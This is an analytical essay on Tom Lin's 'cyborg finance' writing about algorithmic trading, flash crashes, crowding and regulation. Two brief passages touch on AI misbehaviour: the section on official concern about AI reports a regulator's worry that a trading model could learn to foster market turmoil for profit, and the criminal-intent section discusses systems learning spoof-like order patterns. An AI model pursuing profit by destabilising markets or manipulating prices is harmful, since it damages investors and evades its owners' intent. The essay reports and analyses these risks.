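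On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large American market maker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. The firm lost $457 million and almost went bankrupt, according to Treasury & Risk's *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades* (2012). Each order was too quick for a person to stop, but the SEC later found that the errors had gone on for about 45 minutes, and that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 warning emails before the market opened. A working off switch and someone who knew when to use it would have prevented most of the loss.

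Citigroup repeated part of this pattern in London in May 2022. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion by mistake. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the rest through to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of European shares before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million for weak controls.

### From pauses to price bands

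The official report on the Flash Crash had already raised the idea of price bands, a better design than the circuit breaker that failed at Progress Energy. That breaker reacted only after a bad trade had happened, whereas a price band forbids trades outside a set range. US exchanges began using price bands in April 2013 under the name "limit up–limit down". For most large companies the band is 5 percent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and wider near the close. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. With a reference price of $44.57, the band would have prevented anyone from selling Progress Energy below about $42.34.

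Lin quotes Haldane's warning that regulators in 2010 could have blinked and missed their chance to intervene. An automatic rule answers this warning because it does not need a regulator to be watching. The five-second stop in the E-mini market also supports the case for automatic rules, although Aldrich and colleagues left open whether the stop or the correction of delayed price data did more to end the fall.

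The bands have worked well against one-cent trades but less well when many shares move together. On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, they set off 1,278 halts in 471 US stocks and exchange-traded funds. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because dealers could not price a fund while its holdings were halted. In June 2024 an error in the published bands halted trading in dozens of shares, and Berkshire Hathaway's class A stock, worth more than $600,000 a share, appeared to trade at $185.10. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades.

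Price bands for US shares also do not protect other markets. In October 2014 the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds fell sharply and rebounded within 12 minutes, with no news to explain it. The pound lost about 9 percent against the dollar in early Asian trading in October 2016 and soon recovered most of it. Smaller disruptions continued, as Lin had expected. He also reported fears of a "Big One", but none of these episodes became a lasting crisis.

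### Too linked to fail

Lin's other new term, "too linked to fail", describes a firm or product whose collapse would bring down others connected to it, even if it is small. His main example is Long-Term Capital Management, a Connecticut hedge fund with fewer than 200 employees. When its bets went wrong in 1998, after financial crises in Asia and Russia, the Federal Reserve arranged for other financial firms to rescue it with $3.6 billion of their own money.

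The fund had few employees, but at the start of 1998 it held more than $120 billion of assets on less than $5 billion of its own capital, so its lenders had a great deal to lose. Lin also cites AIG, which was among the largest insurers in the world. A subsidiary in London had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, to the major investment banks. When mortgage investments lost value in 2008, AIG owed those banks more collateral than it could raise. AIG shows how dangerous links between firms can be, but it is a poor example of cyborg finance because people negotiated the contracts over years and the demands for collateral built up over months.

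The idea was also older than Lin's name for it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote about institutions "too connected to fail" in April 2009, and US regulators listed interconnectedness alongside size in their 2012 criteria for supervising large financial firms, so Lin's complaint that regulators mostly watched size was already going out of date. He adds the claim that links can run through products and trading strategies as well as through debts between firms.

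The Flash Crash supports that addition. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) found "no one culprit" and described how the trouble spread from one market to others. Traders who bought the falling E-mini protected themselves by selling the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market within seconds without any firm defaulting. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant because both are "interactively complex and tightly coupled". Their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and there is little time to stop a fault from spreading.

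### Crowded trades

Firms that don't trade with each other can still be linked if they follow similar rules. Lin calls this a "crowded trade". As an invented example, suppose that five funds run programs that sell once the market has fallen by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 percent respectively, and that each sale pushes the market down a further 1.5 percentage points.

Bad news then pushes the market down 2 percent. The first program sells, and the fall reaches 3.5 percent, which is past the next trigger. The second program's sale takes it to 5 percent, and the remaining three take it to 6.5, 8 and 9.5 percent. If the triggers had been 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 percent, the first sale would still have taken the fall to 3.5 percent, but no other program would have sold. The number of funds and the size of each fund's sale are the same in both cases, which differ only in how similar the funds' rules are.

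The example leaves out buyers, who often step in when prices look cheap and so keep most small falls small. But it shows why a firm can test its own program carefully and still miss the danger. Each program sells only once, which is harmless alone, and no fund can see what triggers the others to sell. Something like this probably happened in August 2007, when several American hedge funds that chose shares by formula lost heavily over a few days while the wider market barely moved. Researchers suspected that one fund had sold in a hurry and driven down the prices of shares the others also held. Those losses took days, so crowding can do harm without high-speed trading, although speed leaves less time for buyers to step in.

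### Secrecy and cyberattack

Lin has no separate name for the danger of opacity, but it comes up throughout the article. Dark pools hide orders, firms guard their formulas, and regulators need months to reconstruct what happened in minutes. The Flash Crash investigation supports the last point, and the Sarao charges came almost five years after the crash. Opacity also depends on where trading takes place. Kirilenko and colleagues could follow every account in the E-mini because it trades on a single venue, whereas a US share trades on many.

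Lin is less convincing when he suggests that traders could escape circuit breakers by moving to dark pools. The 2010 circuit breaker paused trading in a share across the US markets, and the later price bands also cover dark pools. The stronger concern is that customers cannot check what a dark pool's owner tells them. In 2016 Barclays and Credit Suisse paid a total of $154.3 million to settle charges that they had misled investors about their dark pools, and Barclays admitted wrongdoing.

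Lin warns of cyberattacks, including theft of trading code, attacks on American banks that officials attributed to Iran, and fake trades that could start a crash if fed to automated systems. He asks for more vigilance but cautions against rules that would stifle useful technology. The false Associated Press report of 2013 showed that an attacker could move the market through a trusted news source, without breaking into an exchange or a bank.

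### Official concern about AI and herding

Financial authorities have since extended the worry about crowding to AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on the same few models or data sources could take similar positions and then sell together under stress. It also warned that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely, a possibility Lin had not considered.

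The owner of a trained model may not know what will make it sell, whereas the fund in the invented example has a known trigger, a 4 percent fall. Two firms might not discover that their models behave alike until both are selling.

The evidence so far is mixed. The IMF reported in October 2024 that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas ordinary actively managed share funds took more than a year. Some of the AI funds also traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which might indicate herding. But these funds were few and small, and heavy trading in a crisis does not prove that they were all selling the same assets.

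In 2025, two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, got a more reassuring result when they ran classic laboratory studies of herding with language models as the traders. In these studies, each trader has a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own clues than human subjects had, and so followed the crowd less. But they could be led to herd when herding was profitable if the researchers told them to maximise profit. The experiment also gave each model its own private clue, so it did not test the Bank of England's concern about many firms feeding the same information to the same model.

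That overlap is difficult to measure in real markets. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national regulators, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked consistent data on who used which models and suppliers.

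## Why law falls behind, and what became of the argument

The shortage of data on AI in finance is a recent example of an old complaint, that law falls behind finance. Lin compares law to the tortoise in Aesop's fable and finance to the hare, but says law has yet to catch up. He gives three causes: regulators' authority stops at borders that trading crosses, lawmakers mostly work from precedent and past crises, and financial firms have far more money than the agencies that police them.

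### Borders, crises and budgets

A bank that trades in New York and London has several regulators, whose rules overlap and sometimes conflict, while other parts of the industry have none. Firms can pick the place or legal form with the lightest rules, which is called regulatory arbitrage. Lin's main example is the credit default swap, the contract that brought down AIG. It went largely unregulated before 2008 because the industry had placed it in a gap between securities and commodities rules.

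Politics contributed more to that gap than slow lawmaking did. In 1998, CFTC chair Brooksley Born, whom Lin cites in a footnote, asked whether privately traded derivatives needed closer regulation. Other officials and the industry opposed her, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from oversight by both the CFTC and the SEC. National borders often delay enforcement without preventing it. Sarao traded from his parents' house in west London, but Britain extradited him to the United States.

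Lin does not want a single global regulator. He cites the legal scholar Charles Whitehead's warning about "destructive coordination", in which common rules push firms to manage risk the same way and so crowd into the same trades.

Lin's second cause is that new rules tend to follow crises. The Depression led to the securities acts of 1933 and 1934, the Enron and WorldCom scandals to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the crisis of 2008 to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Lin cites the legal historian Stuart Banner, who found that most major new securities regulation in three centuries of English and American history came right after a crash. The pattern describes these statutes well, but not the rules behind cyborg finance. Decimal prices, Regulation ATS and Regulation NMS did not follow a crash, and according to Lin they encouraged machine trading. Regulators adopted them to redesign the market,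 but did not foresee everything firms would do with the new design.

The evidence on funding is stronger. The SEC told Congress in 2011 that frozen or reduced budgets had forced it to cut its staff by 10 percent, and that its spending on new information technology had fallen by about half. The CFTC's budget rose from $111 million to about $200 million over five years, while the markets it oversaw grew more than tenfold, largely because Dodd-Frank had added swaps. Lin also mentions federal agencies that were still submitting documents on floppy disks in 2013. He concedes that the SEC still won several large cases in 2011 and 2012.

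A regulator can police fast traders without trading fast, but it needs good records. In 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build a consolidated audit trail, a single database of orders and trades across US share markets. Brokers did not begin reporting to it until June 2020, ten years after the Flash Crash. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how to share the database's costs.

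### A millisecond per hundred miles

Lin describes a second gap in resources, between the roughly 400 high-frequency firms and everyone else. The leading firms rent space for their computers at or near the exchange's matching engine, the system that pairs buy orders with sell orders. This practice, called colocation, reduces latency, the time between sending an order and receiving an acknowledgement. Lin quotes an estimate that each 100 miles adds about a millisecond. That is reasonable for a one-way trip, since light takes about 0.8 milliseconds to cover 100 miles of glass fibre, but the acknowledgement must also travel back.

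Firms that receive the same news at the same time may not have the same chance to use it. Suppose a share's price rises on one exchange while an old, cheaper offer is still open on another. Two firms learn of the rise at the same moment and run identical programs, but one has its computer beside the second exchange and the other has its computer 100 miles away. The closer firm buys at the old price, and a millisecond later the other finds the offer gone.

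Lin admits that rich firms have always had advantages and that computers have made trading cheaper for households. He leaves open whether the new gap is unfair. Yadav (2015), in *How Algorithmic Trading Undermines Efficiency in Capital Markets*, gives lawmakers a reason to care that does not depend on fairness. Traders who research companies earn less if fast programs can anticipate their orders, so they have less reason to do the research. Short periods are also easier to model than long ones, which draws effort towards predicting the next few seconds. Prices may then reflect news very quickly but be a poorer guide to which companies use capital well. Yadav acknowledges an opposite effect, because cheap trading lets people act on smaller insights. The argument explains how the harm could arise, but its size would have to be measured.

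### The questions Lin left open

Lin closes his discussion of legal lag with a run of questions, which he does not answer:

- Should regulators put speed limits or fees on high-frequency trading?
- What should dark pools have to disclose?
- How do the laws on fraud and insider trading apply to trading platforms run by AI?
- Can an AI be a legal person?
- How does a crime that requires a guilty mind apply to a machine that has none?
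- Should the duties that financial professionals owe their clients change?
- What should financial regulators do about cyberattacks?
- Should securities law protect short-term investors as well as long-term ones?

By 2026 the United States had no general speed limit on trading and no tax aimed at fast trading, but it let exchanges delay orders. Lin mentions that Royal Bank of Canada had begun delaying some of its customers' orders to protect them from faster traders. Brad Katsuyama, who had led that work, later co-founded the IEX exchange, which delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fibre. IEX, which the SEC approved as an exchange in 2016, handles only a few percent of US share trading.

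Under a rule adopted in 2018, the SEC requires dark pools that trade listed shares to publish details of how they operate. In 2023, it proposed that brokers and advisers remove conflicts of interest from software that steers their customers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

The question about criminal intent can be answered for simple programs. Dodd-Frank defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade goes through. Michael Coscia, a futures trader from New Jersey, used software to do this, and his programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would work like a decoy. A jury convicted him in 2015, and he received a three-year prison sentence. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) recounts his argument that the definition was unconstitutionally vague and describes the Supreme Court as confirming the sentence. In fact,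 the justices declined to hear the case, which left the lower courts' rulings in place.

The jury in that case could look for a guilty mind in the man who had ordered the program. Finding one is much harder when the owner asked only for profit and the system learned from data that placing and cancelling orders moves the price. Scopino (2016), in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, pointed out that many of the CFTC's civil claims also require proof of a culpable mental state. Scopino, a CFTC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, considered using an existing rule that requires firms registered with the agency to supervise their business diligently. Under that rule, the agency could charge a firm with failing to supervise its software without proving that anyone meant to manipulate the market.

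The supervision rule does not cover firms that have no duty to register, which included many that traded only their own money. In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required more of them to register. It withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted three broad principles for exchanges instead. Yadav, in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, was more pessimistic about lawsuits in general, and argued that each of the usual standards of liability falls short in automated markets and that the markets need structural changes.

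Legal personhood for AI systems remains a proposal. *DBOT* (2025), about an AI system for valuing companies, suggests that regulators may need a new class of "autonomous AI investment entities", regulated like people or corporations. Unlike a corporation, however, a trading program has no assets for a court to seize unless the law or its owner provides them. If it has none, personhood could protect the owner from liability and leave injured investors unable to recover their losses.

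### Eleven cliffhangers

Bainbridge's main complaint was that Lin left most of the many questions he raised unanswered. In *The New Investor Cliffhanger*, he compared finishing the article to reaching the end of a thousand-page George R. R. Martin novel and finding a cliffhanger, and he counted eleven cliffhangers in Lin's article. He recalled a colleague's advice that a successful law professor should take an obscure little problem, blow it out of proportion and solve it several times. Lin, he wrote, had instead taken on many large and important problems and had "not yet solved any of them".

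The count is partly a joke, since item four is that computers are really important and item five is that they are "really, really important". Bainbridge also overstated his case when he wrote that Lin didn't discuss how regulators might respond to flash crashes. Lin had discussed circuit breakers and why they might fail. But the complaint is fair for most of the article, especially its treatment of the reasonable investor. Bainbridge said Lin had fully persuaded him that courts must rethink that idea, but had left him with no notion of how.

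Besides proposing the cyborg investor, Lin replied that haste produces bad rules and that a cliff is also a good place from which to look around. In *Vistas of Finance*, he argued that policymakers overestimate risk after a crisis and reach for "sledgehammers rather than scalpels", and that their rules become outdated, leading to a cycle of deregulation and reregulation. In support, he cited Bainbridge, who had himself called parts of Dodd-Frank "quack" corporate governance.

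This is a sensible warning about timing, but it does not answer the charge. If crises produce bad rules, scholars should work out good ones in detail during the quiet years between crises. The better defence is that Lin promised in his footnotes to return to these questions, and did so the next year.

### Ten principles for cyborg finance

In *The New Financial Industry*, Lin sets out ten principles for regulators. Several, such as "embrace reality", "mind the gaps" and "coordinate", are too general to settle a dispute. In others, he recommends better disclosure, rules tailored to particular firms, and funds through which the industry would pay for its own rescues. His most concrete proposals concern speed, cybersecurity and how long rules stay in force.

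To address problems of speed, Lin suggests kill switches, which cut off a malfunctioning trading system such as Knight Capital's. He also proposes releasing sensitive government figures, such as unemployment data, from several places at once. If officials release a number only in Washington, a firm with a fast line to the exchanges gets a head start. Releasing it near each major market at the same time would remove that advantage, though a firm with computers beside the exchange would still trade ahead of a slower firm across town.

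Lin contrasts two ways of getting firms to spend more on cybersecurity. The government could set a standard and fine firms that miss it, or it could offer tax credits and let firms write off the cost of their defences sooner. He prefers to add rewards to penalties. Rewards might well speed up spending, but they would also pay firms for work already planned, and officials would still need a standard to decide which spending qualified.

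Lin's last principle is that financial rules, including those that loosen regulation, should usually expire unless regulators renew them. Price bands for US shares followed roughly this course. They replaced the flawed circuit breakers of 2010, ran as a pilot for six years, and became permanent in 2019 after repeated adjustments. This is good evidence for scheduled review, but it also weakens Lin's complaint about rules made in a crisis, because regulators improved on a hurried response to a crash.

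A drawback of expiry dates is that each renewal gives wealthy firms another chance to weaken a rule, and Lin himself argues that regulators are badly outmatched in lobbying contests. The same problem affects his call for more private regulation, which he defends because the industry has the money and expertise that government lacks. He insists that he is not calling for deregulation, and in a footnote he quotes John Mack, then head of Morgan Stanley, admitting that "we cannot control ourselves".

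The case for tailored rules has a similar weakness, because tailoring rules to each kind of firm would tend to lengthen a rulebook that Lin already finds too long. He complains that Dodd-Frank runs to 848 pages, compared with 37 for the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933. He takes the comparison from another speech by Haldane, who used it to argue for simpler rules.

The 2014 article partly answers Bainbridge, because a regulator could act on its proposals for kill switches, data releases and expiry dates. But Lin adds very little about the investor, repeating that new investors are cyborgs and that regulators should treat them "accordingly".

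### Cyborg finance in Washington

Lin took the argument to the SEC in a letter in April 2014, a month after the agency held a discussion on cybersecurity. He argued that fast, connected markets create new systemic risks, that hybrid decision-makers do not fit traditional regulation, that firms need incentives as well as penalties, and that private regulation should play a larger role. That November the SEC adopted binding technology standards for exchanges and other important market systems. His letter probably had little influence on them, because the agency had proposed them in March 2013 and they relied on obligations, whereas Lin had emphasised incentives.

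The name "cyborg finance" spread more easily than Lin's proposals did. The Regulatory Review used it in the title of *The Rise of Cyborg Finance*, a summary of the 2014 article. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner who later chaired the agency, used it more prominently in a lecture on 1 December 2015. He said that machines were taking over the leading role people had once had in finance, and he used Lin's term for the result (Giancarlo, 2015, *Guest Lecture of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo, Harvard Law School*).

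Temple Law announced that Giancarlo had "discussed" Lin's research. The discussion was brief, but he used the 2013 article with some care, citing it in seven footnotes. Two support his warnings about cyberattacks, including programs that flood markets with false data. Others support points about sudden volatility, crowded positions, computers that misread data and the limits of traditional regulation, and one credits Lin with the phrase. None cites Lin's account of the new investor.

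Giancarlo and Lin agreed on more than is apparent from the footnotes. Giancarlo wanted "many carrots and a few sticks" in cybersecurity, and he expected any detailed rule on automated trading to be obsolete by the time the government published it. He wanted working groups of trading firms to set best practices, which exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies would then adopt as standards. Lin made a similar case for private regulation, but Giancarlo did not cite him on this point and had spent thirteen years as an executive at a trading-platform company.

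A week before the lecture, the CFTC published its plan for Regulation Automated Trading. Giancarlo (2015), in *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, noted that automated trading made up as much as 70 percent of regulated futures markets. He told the Harvard audience that he had many reservations about the plan. The broad principles that replaced the plan in 2020 were closer to his approach and to Lin's, but nothing in the record ties them to Lin's articles.

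### From investors to manipulators and flawed data

Lin returned to two of his open questions in later articles. In *The New Market Manipulation*, which the *Emory Law Journal* published in 2017, he took up computer fraud, using the term "cybernetic market manipulation" for schemes that exploit electronic markets, including spoofing and spreading false information online. The 2013 article had treated cyberattacks mainly as threats from hackers and hostile states. The later one added traders who use the market's ordinary trading systems to deceive other traders, as Sarao did. It also proposed remedies, including better cybersecurity, higher standards for the firms that stand between investors and markets, and simpler investment strategies for ordinary people, who are less exposed to manipulated prices if they rarely trade.

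*Artificial Intelligence, Finance, and the Law*, published in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2019, covers something closer to what people now mean by AI. In 2013 Lin had worried that models leave out rare events and human unpredictability. In 2019 he added the danger of biased data, which can lead a system to repeat past unfairness even when its code works as intended. For example, a lender that trains software on its old decisions may teach it to reject the same kinds of applicants its staff used to reject. A legal category for investors would not help those applicants, who may never have bought a share.
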